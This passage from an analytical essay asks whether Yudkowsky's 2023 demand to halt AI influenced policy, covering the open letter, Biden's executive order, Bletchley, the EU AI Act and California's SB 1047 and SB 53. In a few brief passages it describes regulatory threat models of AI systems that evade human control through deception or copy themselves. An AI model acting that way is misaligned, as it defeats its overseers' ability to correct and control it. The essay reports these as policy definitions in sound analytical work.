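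The open letter is the hardest to separate from the halt demand, and a small study suggests why many experts signed it. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to 143 signers, drawn from the first hundred with public email addresses and nearly all the early ones at MIT. They received 37 replies and interviewed 21 signers. They wrote the study for a university course, without peer review, and acknowledged that the sample was very small and biased.

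Almost none of the signers had much hope that the letter would lead to a six-month pause, and several did not want one. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Moshe Vardi of Rice University "disagreed with almost every line." One anonymous signer had not read the whole letter. A large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter described, and many cared more about disinformation, fraud or lost jobs.

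Several people who signed the letter calling for a moratorium did so to draw attention to AI's risks and the need for regulation. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave as expected, said he would be happy if the letter drew attention to the risks and to proposed regulations, even though the moratorium failed. Peter Reiner, a psychiatry professor, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, though he said nobody could know whether they had slowed down. One exception was James Koppel, a software researcher, who opposed building anything more powerful than GPT-4 and argued that even a 1 per cent chance of extinction would be too much.

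Struckman and Kupiec collected these answers weeks after the letter had become famous, so some signers may have remembered wanting the attention because the letter had since received it. Even so, the answers complicate any claim about the influence of Yudkowsky's article. Many moderates had knowingly signed a demand that went further than their own views in order to get milder rules discussed, which is close to what the article's supporters later said it had achieved. The institute had also approached hundreds of these experts weeks before it published the letter, so the article cannot have prompted them to sign.

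Hinton's warning gave journalists and officials a better-known person to cite. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) said he "warns anyone who'll listen" that AI could take control and obliterate people, and mentioned Altman and OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever alongside him. Hinton brought the danger into the news but did not ask for a halt. The title of WNYC Studios' interview with him, *Geoffrey Hinton*, includes the claim that it is "far too late" to stop AI.

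The extinction statement went further in leaving out remedies. Altman had criticised the open letter for lacking technical detail about where a pause was needed, but he signed the statement, as did many other prominent people who had not signed the letter. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) remarked that the statement's 22 words hardly contained more detail but got rid of "that contentious pause business altogether". According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023), the text was short because the signers did not necessarily agree about what the threat would look like or how to stop it. Dan Hendrycks, the Center for AI Safety's director, said he had not wanted to push for a menu of 30 interventions.

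The article may have helped prepare the way for the statement. Hendrycks told The New York Times that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private, which is consistent with the idea that one person's frankness makes it easier for others to speak. But Hinton's example or the open letter could equally have had that effect. The executives also had their own reasons to speak when they did, since they were already talking to the president about regulation.

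### The executive order

Biden's order of October 2023 came seven months after Yudkowsky's article, but work on it had begun earlier. In the briefing transcript published by The American Presidency Project, Jean-Pierre described a federal process that was already "underway" before Doocy quoted Yudkowsky. This timing does not fully rule out the article's influence. The administration's principles of October 2022 dealt with matters such as discrimination and privacy, and contained nothing like the order's requirement that companies report their largest training runs, so the plan had changed in between.

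The White House certainly knew of the demand after Doocy's question, but this is weak evidence that the demand influenced anyone, because staff would have heard of it either way.

The order's content comes closer to Yudkowsky's proposals than most people would expect. Companies had to report training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations, which was more than any known run had used at the time. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were, a mild version of the tracking Yudkowsky had wanted. The order's definition of a dangerous model listed systems that could help people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, then systems that could evade human control through deception.

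But the open letter's signatories had also wanted tracking, and the administration had already used chips as a policy tool before either text existed, when it restricted the sale of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Most of the order dealt with subjects Yudkowsky had barely mentioned, including fraud, civil rights, jobs and privacy.

Officials gave other reasons for Biden's interest in AI. Levy (2024) described in *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar* how Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, took a laptop into the Oval Office in March 2023 and showed him what was coming. Levy attributed the order to ChatGPT, which had "stunned the world." Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, said that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard how a program could clone a voice from three seconds of sound. According to Fortune (2023), the prospect of such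 fakes led Biden to prioritize labels and watermarks for AI-generated material. These measures address deception and fraud, and would have made sense even if nobody had predicted extinction.

Reed did mention one story about AI that turns on people. Biden had watched the film *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, whose villain is a rogue AI, at Camp David. If he had not already been worried, Reed said in remarks that Fortune (2023) reported, "he saw plenty more to worry about." Reed was describing an addition to an existing concern, and a good anecdote can exaggerate the film's influence. Still, it shows that a president could encounter the idea of a machine beyond human control somewhere other than in TIME.

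Barack Obama also influenced President Biden's AI executive order. Aides told Landers and Barr (2023), in *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order*, that he had helped to draft it. According to an NBC News account relayed by TheBlaze, the two men spoke by telephone in June 2023 and agreed to get the most out of the technology while limiting its risks. Obama then kept in touch with Biden's senior staff about the order and helped lay the groundwork for the companies' voluntary commitments. He had been discussing superintelligence in public since 2016, so Yudkowsky's article would not have introduced him to the subject.

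How much should it count against the article that these people named other causes? An official has little to gain from crediting a man whom the press secretary had laughed about. Suppose, with figures invented for the purpose, that an observer starts with a 20 per cent belief that the article influenced the order. The observer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that an official would admit the influence if it was real, and a 2 per cent chance that one would claim it if it was not. When nobody mentions the article, the belief should fall to

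0.20 × 0.70 / (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.98) ≈ 0.15,

or 15 per cent. If a single official had mentioned it, the same sum would give 79 per cent. Silence is cheap for people with something to be embarrassed about, so it can lower the estimate only a little.

The better reason to doubt the article's influence is that the order is easy to explain without it. The companies had promised in July to test their models before release and share information about risks, so a duty to report test results added little. They had also asked for rules. *The Problems Biden's AI Order Must Address* (Keegan, 2023) says that Altman had "implored members of Congress" to regulate AI. Surveys showed that most Americans were in favour too. A company that expects regulation has good reason to ask early for a kind it can accept. The July commitments, which the companies could break without penalty, look like the result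 of that sort of negotiation, which would explain them without a threat to close data centers.

In 2024 Republican Senator Ted Cruz complained to federal agencies about another possible channel of influence, staff on loan from outside organisations. He alleged that these AI fellows might be serving their organisations' funders, including Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and that large AI companies were steering policy "from the inside." The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* traced links between two Biden officials, Ben Buchanan and Jason Matheny, and a Georgetown University think tank. It added that these ties did not mean the think tank or its donors had dictated anyone's opinions. Buchanan and Matheny had both worked on AI and security for years before 2023. If people like them put the reporting rule into the order, people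 in government were already worried about advanced AI before Yudkowsky wrote his article.

### The Bletchley summit

The fear of extinction is much easier to find in Britain. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in May 2023, and the official account of the meeting listed existential threats among the risks discussed. *Rishi Sunak mentions "existential threats" in talk with OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic CEOs* (2023) had drawn comments by 25 May, five days before the Center for AI Safety published its statement. One commenter objected to the quotation marks in the title because Sunak himself had not used the words.

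So the British government was already talking about extinction before the statement appeared. By then the article and the open letter had been out for eight weeks, and Hinton had left Google. The three executives in the room are a more direct explanation, since each signed the statement within days.

Sunak announced the summit in June. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) described policymakers at the time as panicked by the one-sentence statement and the spread of chatbots like ChatGPT. In a speech on 26 October, Sunak quoted the statement almost in full as the view of "hundreds of the world's leading AI experts", according to Jersey Evening Post's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* (2023). He added that people did not need to lose sleep over the risk now and that he did not want to be alarmist. Before the speech, his government had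 released a paper concluding that there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future AI. But government scientists thought such a threat "highly unlikely", City A.M.'s *No10* reported.

*UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's Speech on AI* quotes the statement he was relying on and announces the AI Safety Institute, which would test new models for everything from bias and misinformation to "the most extreme risks of all". This is about as good as evidence of influence gets, but it supports the influence of the statement rather than the article. For the article to have caused the institute, it would have had to bring about the statement first, and the case for that was already weak.

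The demand could also have influenced policy through Ian Hogarth, the investor whom Sunak chose in June to lead the taskforce that became the institute. In April, Hogarth had published a long essay in the Financial Times that called for a slowdown in the race towards what he called "God-like AI". He shared much of Yudkowsky's fear, and his essay appeared about two weeks after Yudkowsky's. But he had been writing about the politics of AI since at least 2018, and an essay of that length takes time to prepare.

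The summit gave moderates some of what they had asked for. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* lists a British institute that would work with a new American one, an international advisory panel modelled on the climate panel, and a report led by Yoshua Bengio on the state of the science. Bengio had signed both the open letter and the statement. Sunak claimed that the summit's achievements would "tip the balance in favor of humanity" (Kinnard, 2023, *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*).

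None of it obliged companies to do anything. Sunak had said in the October speech that Britain would not rush to regulate, and Parliament has since passed no law that would let the institute block a release. The writer Calum Chace thought the lasting result was that political leaders had publicly raised the possibility of extinction. "The taboo is broken," he wrote in *The Bletchley Park summit on AI safety*. He also reported that members of the opposition Labour Party thought Sunak was using the event to look for his next job.

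### The rules that bind companies

The European Union's rules for general-purpose models are the most important binding measure on the list, but they do not clearly pass the first test, because they were being drafted before Yudkowsky's article appeared. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. That year, the Future of Life Institute urged that the Act cover general-purpose systems, which can serve many purposes and so escape rules written for particular uses. By December 2022, nearly four months before the article, the member states had agreed on a draft that included these systems.

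That draft was much weaker than the final law, so later events could still have mattered. ChatGPT turned an obscure category into a product that legislators had used. On 17 April 2023, a dozen members of the European Parliament who were drafting the Act published a statement explicitly responding to the open letter. They found parts of the letter alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed urgent political attention. They promised rules for it and called for a summit of world leaders.

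The Act's final text reflects some of the fear of losing control of AI. Its preamble mentions models that might copy themselves or depart from what people intend, and attributes these concerns to international discussions, which by then included Bletchley. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Negotiators settled on that figure in December 2023, five weeks after Biden's order set a similar kind of threshold ten times higher.

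AI companies, meanwhile, lobbied for weaker rules. TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had pressed European officials to soften the EU's AI Act while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was calling for regulation around the world. In November, after lobbying by European start-ups, the governments of France, Germany and Italy proposed that makers of foundation models should mostly regulate themselves. The binding rules for these models survived, but in a weaker form than Parliament had wanted. The demand for a halt may have made the rules look moderate by comparison, but not enough to keep three of the EU's largest member states from opposing them.

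SB 53 is the law that best fits Yudkowsky's fear. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control and contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars in damage. Some of the law's backers came from the community that had discussed extinction for years. But the law came two and a half years after the article. In between, the governor vetoed SB 1047 and then asked a group of academics to advise him, and SB 53's sponsor drew on their report, which recommended transparency and incident reporting. Developers were by then publishing safety plans voluntarily, so the law mostly required them to continue. New York's legislators followed a similar course, and the final RAISE Act borrows much of its language from SB 53.

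In both states, the demand for a halt and the moderate rules may well have come from a common source. Soares's friend, who had helped draft SB 1047, came from Yudkowsky's wider circle and is unlikely to have first learned of the danger from the TIME article. People in that circle had begun writing about how to govern powerful AI long before TIME published it.

Later events in Washington suggest that new AI capabilities can lead a government to consider regulation even without a demand for a halt. In 2026 Trump's White House considered an executive order that would require the government to test and approve models before their release, according to Encode, a campaign group that backed SB 53. Kevin Hassett, one of the president's economic advisers, compared the idea to approving a new drug. Trump had earlier revoked Biden's milder order, but officials were now meeting technology companies about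 Anthropic's Mythos and other models that could be dangerous in cyberattacks.

### Two texts in the same week

On 30 March, Jean-Pierre referred to a letter "released yesterday," so the White House placed the letter's release on the same day as the article's. Dates alone cannot separate the effects of the letter, the article and GPT-4, which had been released two weeks earlier.

Other countries provide a little evidence about whether the demand mattered. In April 2023 China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, and it issued the final version in July, before either the American order or the European agreement. These rules were largely about controlling what chatbots could say, and nothing suggests that an American magazine article inspired them. ChatGPT was evidently enough to make a government act fast. The Chinese case does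 much less to explain why Western governments came to include loss of control among the dangers.

How officials responded to each text is more informative. Senators questioning Altman on 16 May 2023 raised the six-month pause, and he answered that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. The European legislators answered the open letter, and Sunak quoted the extinction statement. When Doocy asked about Yudkowsky's article, the room laughed. Two months later, when a reporter asked the White House about the extinction statement, "no one laughed", according to *AI #14*, a newsletter on AI from that week. The prediction had hardly changed, but the people making it now included the heads of the leading laboratories, and they were not calling for bombing.

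Citations are good evidence of direct influence, but they rarely show whether the article changed how readers saw more moderate proposals. A Senate aide who found audits more sensible after reading the article would still have cited the open letter or a think tank's paper on audits. A drafter put off by the article would be equally unlikely to record that reaction. The radical flank effect that matters most here could therefore have helped or hurt moderate rules without appearing in the record of speeches and hearings.

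The author's organisation, MIRI, also kept its access to policymakers after the demand. In December 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held a closed forum on AI doomsday scenarios and invited MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, among others. We don't know whether the article helped to put extinction on Schumer's agenda, or whether Hinton, Bengio and the laboratories' own chief executives would have done so without it, because nobody has published the relevant conversations. Under American law the public can begin to request the Biden White House's internal records in January 2030, and these should include drafts of the executive order.

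## How opponents used the demand, and what it cost moderates

Levin had heard people in Washington cite the airstrike line as a reason to ignore "doomers". Opponents' published texts are stronger evidence, because readers can check whom the opponents were attacking and what those people had asked for. The best known appeared ten weeks after Yudkowsky's article.

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), said he wrote *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington (Shin, 2023). In the essay, he complained that believers in killer AI wanted "bizarre and extreme restrictions", from a ban on AI development to "military airstrikes on datacenters and nuclear war". His links in this passage lead to Yudkowsky's article, but also to news reports about Geoffrey Hinton, who had not asked for a halt, and about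 the open letter, whose signatories had asked for a six-month pause. Andreessen then wrote as if they all held one position, which he said might require "large amounts of physical violence and death".

He then called concern about AI risk an apocalypse cult. He quoted a definition of millenarianism, the belief in a coming total transformation of society, and added his own examples in brackets, including airstrikes on data centers and "nuclear strikes on unregulated AI". Two months earlier, Yudkowsky had publicly denied wanting nuclear strikes.

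Andreessen objected to new AI restrictions in general rather than to any particular bill, and he stretched the word "doomer" to cover people who worried about misinformation or lost jobs. A campaigner who wanted audits of hiring software could thus be given the same label as Yudkowsky. Alan Jacobs, a humanities scholar who sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, called Yudkowsky "scarcely a typical critic of AI" in marginal notes on the essay and complained that Andreessen had treated the most extreme critic as characteristic of the rest.

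Andreessen used the mention of airstrikes to justify attacking his opponents' motives. He wrote that he normally avoided doing this, but that they were already calling for violence. But he had already questioned their motives several pages earlier, using an economists' story about Prohibition. Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they sincerely thought drink was ruining society, and bootleggers supported it because they made money selling illegal drink. In AI, Andreessen wrote, the bootleggers are company heads who want regulation to protect them from new competitors, along with researchers and activists who are paid to spread panic. Yudkowsky's TIME article gave him his most vivid evidence for the cult, but he could have made this charge and most of the essay's other arguments without it.

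A reader's comment on the newsletter Not Boring shows how the airstrike line could count against a much milder rule, such as licensing. The reader described a debate ranging from "AI doomsdayers who want to bomb data centers" to libertarians, and found it hard to side with anyone who would use force to block private enterprise. The reader accepted that airline pilots need licences but doubted that training a language model required anything similar. Airstrikes and licences both depend on state coercion, so a libertarian can reject them for the same reason. Yudkowsky had made the same connection when he defended his article by saying that all law rests on force.

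### What SB 1047 would have required

The label's use mattered most when a bill was under consideration. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reports that the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used a very large amount of computing power. It required developers to test whether such a model could help someone make weapons of mass destruction or attack critical infrastructure, and barred them from releasing one that posed an "unreasonable risk" of "critical harm".

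The version Goldman described in July also required annual audits and a certificate of compliance, which developers would sign under penalty of perjury. Wiener said the attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe occurred after a developer had failed to test a model or reduce its risks. In August he removed the criminal liability. The bill also protected whistleblowers and required developers to be able to shut down a model they controlled. The shutdown requirement was the part of the bill closest to Yudkowsky's demand, but a company that shut down one dangerous model could still train another.

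The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who urged Newsom to sign the bill in *In Support of SB 1047*, thought it did "remarkably little" given how fierce the argument had become. Its co-sponsors were the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction that asked for no particular policy; Encode Justice, a youth group; and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive organisation that wanted a public computing cluster for researchers. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA also supported the bill. Bengio and Musk had signed the open letter for a six-month pause, but the co-sponsors were not campaigning for a halt and the bill would not have imposed one.

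Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice told Goldman that the co-sponsors had tried to focus on "super-reasonable issues" and had not expected such a large counter-offensive. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did a16z, the start-up investor Y Combinator and many academics. A year and a half of publicity for a far more radical demand may have made the bill look harmless to people with less at stake, but it did not reassure these opponents, and the moderates still faced an expensive fight.

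### "Doomer billionaires"

Opponents of SB 1047 often described its backers as effective altruists. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, and its donors paid for much of the early work on AI safety. Its reputation suffered in 2022 with the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by one of the movement's largest donors, Sam Bankman-Fried. When Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, saw a list of groups linked to the movement that supported the bill, he wrote, "EA just doing EA things," without mentioning a halt.

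Other opponents preferred the word "doomer". *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, an article about the August amendments in the newsletter From the New World, blamed the bill on "unscientific Doomer billionaires" who believed in human extinction and paid the salaries of the Center for AI Safety. It conceded that the bill had improved, but compared the change to nuking Silicon Valley twice instead of three times.

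The policy writer Dean Ball came closest to using a demand for a halt against SB 1047. His article *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* appeared that August in Pirate Wires, whose founder, Mike Solana, had ridiculed Yudkowsky's article the year before. Ball argued that Wiener had ignored nearly everyone except the effective altruists, and he placed the bill among much more drastic ideas from what he called the broader AI policymaking community. One of these ideas came from the start-up Conjecture, which had proposed a single multinational consortium to develop the most advanced AI. By Ball's account, all AI development outside the consortium would be illegal.

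That proposal is a global halt with one exception, and Ball did not claim that Wiener or the bill's co-sponsors supported it. This was guilt by association, and it did not depend on Yudkowsky. Ball used "doomer" or a variant eight times without mentioning him, his article or airstrikes. By 2024, people worried about AI had published enough radical proposals that an opponent could choose among them. A critic who blames Yudkowsky for the label has to show that the other proposals would not have been enough to prompt it.

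Ball's own account also counts against the idea that the label denied moderates access to policymakers. He wrote that legislators had turned to doomer groups after ChatGPT's release because no one else showed up. He thought that senators in Washington had calmed down after hearing from a wider range of experts, including the doomers, at a series of forums. By this account, the safety groups kept their access but lost influence because policymakers began hearing from competing groups.

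Some elected officials objected more politely. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the House of Representatives, wrote to Wiener that the bill was "skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination and lost jobs (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Her criticism of the bill's view of the danger did not depend on calling anyone an extremist, and she could have made it even if nobody had ever proposed a halt.

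Wiener's allies responded by putting less emphasis on extinction. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm told KQED that people could support the bill without believing that a machine would wake up and kill everyone, and that it would also help against hackers, hostile states and biological weapons. Opponents noticed the change, and From the New World's *The Past and Future of AI Safety* described how the movement's "original sci-fi logic" had given way to familiar arguments about terrorism and social media.

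Here ridicule may have done real harm. Some of the bill's backers feared extinction above all but made their public case mainly on other grounds, which Soares thought such advocates should not do. But people ridiculed talk of killer robots before the demand for a halt, and Calvin's reply was also true. Someone who wants to prevent both extinction and terrorist attacks has an ordinary reason to mention the attacks to an audience that cares more about them.

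### The governor's reasons

The bill passed the legislature despite the label. The state Senate first approved it 32 to 1 in May 2024. According to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a supporter's account based partly on anonymous sources, the Assembly then passed it 49 to 15 and the Senate gave final approval 29 to 9. Californians favoured the bill by 62 per cent to 25 in a poll whose neutral wording the two camps had agreed on.

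Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's threshold. He wrote that rules for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also complained that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing, and worried about curtailing innovation.

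In his message, he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with anyone who thought there was no problem to solve. He did not mention a pause or a halt, call the bill's supporters doomers, cultists or effective altruists, or otherwise repeat opponents' claim that the bill was the work of extremists.

Lofgren's milder objection may have influenced Newsom's veto message. CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce's news service, reported that she supported AI governance "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". Newsom used the same eight words in his message to describe the work of the federal AI Safety Institute. They could both have taken a stock phrase from somewhere else, but Lofgren and seven other members of Congress had written to him about the bill in August. If her letters did influence him, he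 adopted her demand for evidence but left out the mention of existential risk.

Supporters of the bill doubted that the stated reasons for the veto were the real ones. *Our Side of the Story* argues that no one had wanted the bill to cover small models. Opponents had demanded guarantees that it would not, and supporters had gladly given them. It speculates that Newsom was repaying wealthy allies, especially the investor Ron Conway, who had helped him survive a recall election in 2021 and reportedly lobbied against the bill. This is a guess by the losing side. If it is right, the lack of any mention of doomers in the veto message is weaker evidence that they didn't influence the decision, because Newsom would have been leaving out other reasons too. But a favour to a donor would not have depended on Yudkowsky's article either.

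### How often opponents made each charge

This table helps show how much opponents relied on the extremist label by comparing four of the texts discussed above, which range from a general polemic to an official decision. "Yes" means that the charge appears anywhere in the text.

| Text | Airstrikes or war | Doomers or a cult | Effective altruists | Backers' private interests | Harm to innovation or research |
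|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen, June 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ball, August 2024 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| From the New World, August 2024 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Newsom, September 2024 | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Only the text that was not about SB 1047 mentions the airstrikes. All four writers worried about innovation or research, and the three polemicists all claimed that money or power lay behind the push for regulation, though they disagreed about whose. Andreessen suspected the heads of AI companies, From the New World blamed billionaire donors, and Ball pointed to people who might gain jobs or business from enforcing the law.

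Opponents were more courteous when they wrote to officials. On 2 August 2024, a16z (2024), whose co-founder had written about an apocalypse cult the year before, told Wiener that it was confident he wanted to protect Californians, but that his bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken American leadership. Signatories of a joint letter published by the trade association NetChoice (2024) granted that supporters had amended the bill in good faith, but objected that it regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, told KQED that the bill was "as well-intentioned as it is ill-informed."

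The public campaign also appealed to economic fears. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that a16z had set up a website claiming the bill would let China take the lead in AI. Y Combinator organised a letter saying that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse, which Wiener called categorically false. Opponents mostly talked about what compliance would cost start-ups, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). They also commissioned a poll with slanted wording. According to *Our Side of the Story*, which parodied the question, the slant consisted of warnings about lost innovation and a new bureaucracy. A slanted poll would have been a natural place to call the bill's backers extremists if opponents had thought that more persuasive.

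This comparison is limited because four texts are not a representative sample, and counting charges does not measure how persuasive they were. Levin's evidence also concerned informal conversations, where a lobbyist who writes respectful letters to senators can still joke about bombing data centers. An aide might remember one mention of an airstrike after forgetting ten arguments about compliance costs.

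Of the four texts, only Andreessen's essay would be different without the airstrikes in Yudkowsky's article. SB 1047's opponents could still have objected to the bill's liability rules and its possible effect on freely downloadable models, pointed to the movement's donors, and used the word "doomer". Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, told Goldman that he agreed with the aim of making developers more accountable, but that the bill reflected a misunderstanding of how coalitions of researchers and public bodies also train models. Dan Hendrycks, the Center for AI Safety's director, thought venture capitalists would probably have opposed the bill "irrespective of its content".

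Hendrycks had an interest in saying so, but one episode from the campaign supports him. Many opponents claimed that the bill was an attempt by the big AI companies to shut out competitors. That claim should have become harder to defend when OpenAI, Google and Meta came out against the bill, but *Our Side of the Story* recalls no opponent who dropped it. The claim probably never depended much on evidence, and the same may be true of the charge of extremism.

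The label did not prevent cooperation afterwards either. After the veto, Ball discussed the safety movement's possible next steps in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047*. In a passage that his opponents quote at length in *Our Side of the Story*, he called the movement pro-science and "a long-term friend" of people who want technological progress. He suggested breaking the bill into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protection and transparency requirements. California adopted transparency and whistleblower rules a year later in SB 53. Ball was worried that autumn by some supporters' threat to ally with unions and other critics of technology in a much broader campaign. The demand for a halt does not seem to have frightened him into compromise, since he was responding to that political threat instead.

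### Overriding state laws

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use a large budget bill to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters of state laws included Republicans who cared about children's safety, musicians' rights or the powers of the states, and whose support did not depend on trusting people worried about extinction. In December President Trump renewed the effort with an executive order that directed federal officials to challenge state AI laws.

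David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, was a leading advocate of overriding the states. He had said in August that the "Doomer narratives were wrong", and in October he accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators and blamed it for the wave of state legislation. Anthropic was building some of the most powerful models in the world and had not asked for a halt. Sacks's accusation combined Andreessen's two charges by casting the company as both a source of panic and a bootlegger hoping to profit from it.

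Andreessen later focused more on his opponents' funding. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes him dismissing efforts to warn the public about AI as "propaganda" paid for with "unaccountable dark money". By then venture capitalists and AI executives were financing Leading the Future, a network of pro-industry political action committees that had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed $140 million. A complaint about secret donors can hurt a moderate group as easily as a radical one, whatever policies either has called for.

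### Violence and the charge of incitement

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Officers reportedly found a manifesto listing the names and home addresses of other AI executives. The suspect had written online about the risk of extinction from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years.

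The Transformer article suggested that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of warning about extinction before building a political movement that could give people's anger an outlet. It argued that arson might seem the lesser evil to a radicalised young man who believes that superintelligence will kill everyone. PauseAI replied that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". The article also noted that decades of climate warnings had not led to the violence against oil executives that this theory might predict. Many people who celebrated the attack online came from outside the AI safety community and seemed angrier about billionaires than about extinction.

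One suspect's messages cannot show that the demand for a halt caused the attack. He may already have had his fear when he found PauseAI, a group that shared it. Two other people were arrested within 48 hours for shooting at the same house, and they reportedly had no connection with him. Yudkowsky had asked only governments to act, and had warned in 2023 that confusing lawful force with private violence might encourage terrorists.

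A smaller incident traces more directly to his article. John Sherman, a video producer, became interested in AI after reading it in TIME. The Center for AI Safety, a more moderate organisation, later hired him as its director of public engagement, but parted ways with him a little over two weeks afterwards, when clips surfaced in which he had told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to go to the laboratories and "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down. The center said that such statements did not reflect its values.

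### The opposite extreme

Accelerationists think AI should advance as fast as possible and reject almost any limit on it. Andreessen became their best-known spokesman in October 2023 with a manifesto. According to Fortune's *Marc Andreessen just dropped a ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’* (2023), he imagined in it 50 billion people settling other planets. On a16z's website, he declared that more technology could solve any material problem. He also wrote that holding AI back was a form of murder if people died whom AI could have saved. His position is about as far from moderate regulation as Yudkowsky's demand, but in the opposite direction.

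Contrast should work for this extreme too. The voter in the earlier example stands at 5 on the scale and, after hearing about a halt, prefers licensing at 6.5 to voluntary standards at 3. Suppose she also hears Andreessen denounce every limit on AI, which makes voluntary standards seem stricter to her, at 4. They are now 1 away from her view, while licensing is 1.5 away, so she goes back to voluntary standards. The figures are invented, but they illustrate how one extreme can cancel the effect of the other.

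Accelerationists can also help moderates by making opposition to any rule look reckless. Senator Wiener tried to use them this way. Ball complained that Wiener kept calling his bill "light-touch" and its opponents a vocal minority of billionaire accelerationists, although they included members of Congress from Wiener's own party and hundreds of academics. Andreessen had used the same tactic from the other side in 2023. Wiener also told Goldman that the fight reminded him of the rival gangs in *West Side Story*, a comparison that makes both sides look extreme and leaves the moderate position open to someone else.

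Because both camps became much more vocal in 2023, researchers can't easily tell which of them made a moderate rule look sensible later. A voter who came to support safety testing that winter may have been comparing it with Yudkowsky's moratorium or reacting against Andreessen's manifesto. People also disagree about who counts as extreme. One reader of the newsletter Not Boring disagreed with its case for a middle ground because it would put Andreessen's business partner Ben Horowitz in the extreme camp.

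Newsom's veto message is the clearest case of an official choosing a middle position. He rejected the view that there was no problem to solve and pointed to more than a dozen narrower AI bills he had signed in the previous 30 days, but he refused to sign SB 1047. In his message, Wiener's bill was the furthest position on the side of regulation. If he had included the demand for a halt, the bill would have been well short of the furthest position.

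## Whether a halt is still a radical demand

A radical demand makes moderate proposals look mild only while their audience finds the demand extreme. In March 2023, most reporters and officials saw Yudkowsky's demand for a worldwide halt that way. By December 2026, fewer people would have dismissed it. Members of the US Congress and the British Parliament had introduced bills to ban superintelligence, and the heads of three leading AI companies had called for slower development. If support for a worldwide halt has become an ordinary opinion, its supporters are no longer a radical flank, and proposals for licensing or testing gain little from being compared with it.

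### What people tell pollsters

The American public was less hostile to stopping AI than the laughter at the White House suggested. In April 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities found that about half of American adults supported a pause on AI research like the one the open letter proposed, and about a quarter opposed it. That September, 63 per cent of voters told the AI Policy Institute that regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence. People can easily agree with a one-sentence proposal, and neither question mentioned closing data centers or risking a war. Still, the answers suggest that stopping AI looked extreme mainly to journalists, officials and companies.

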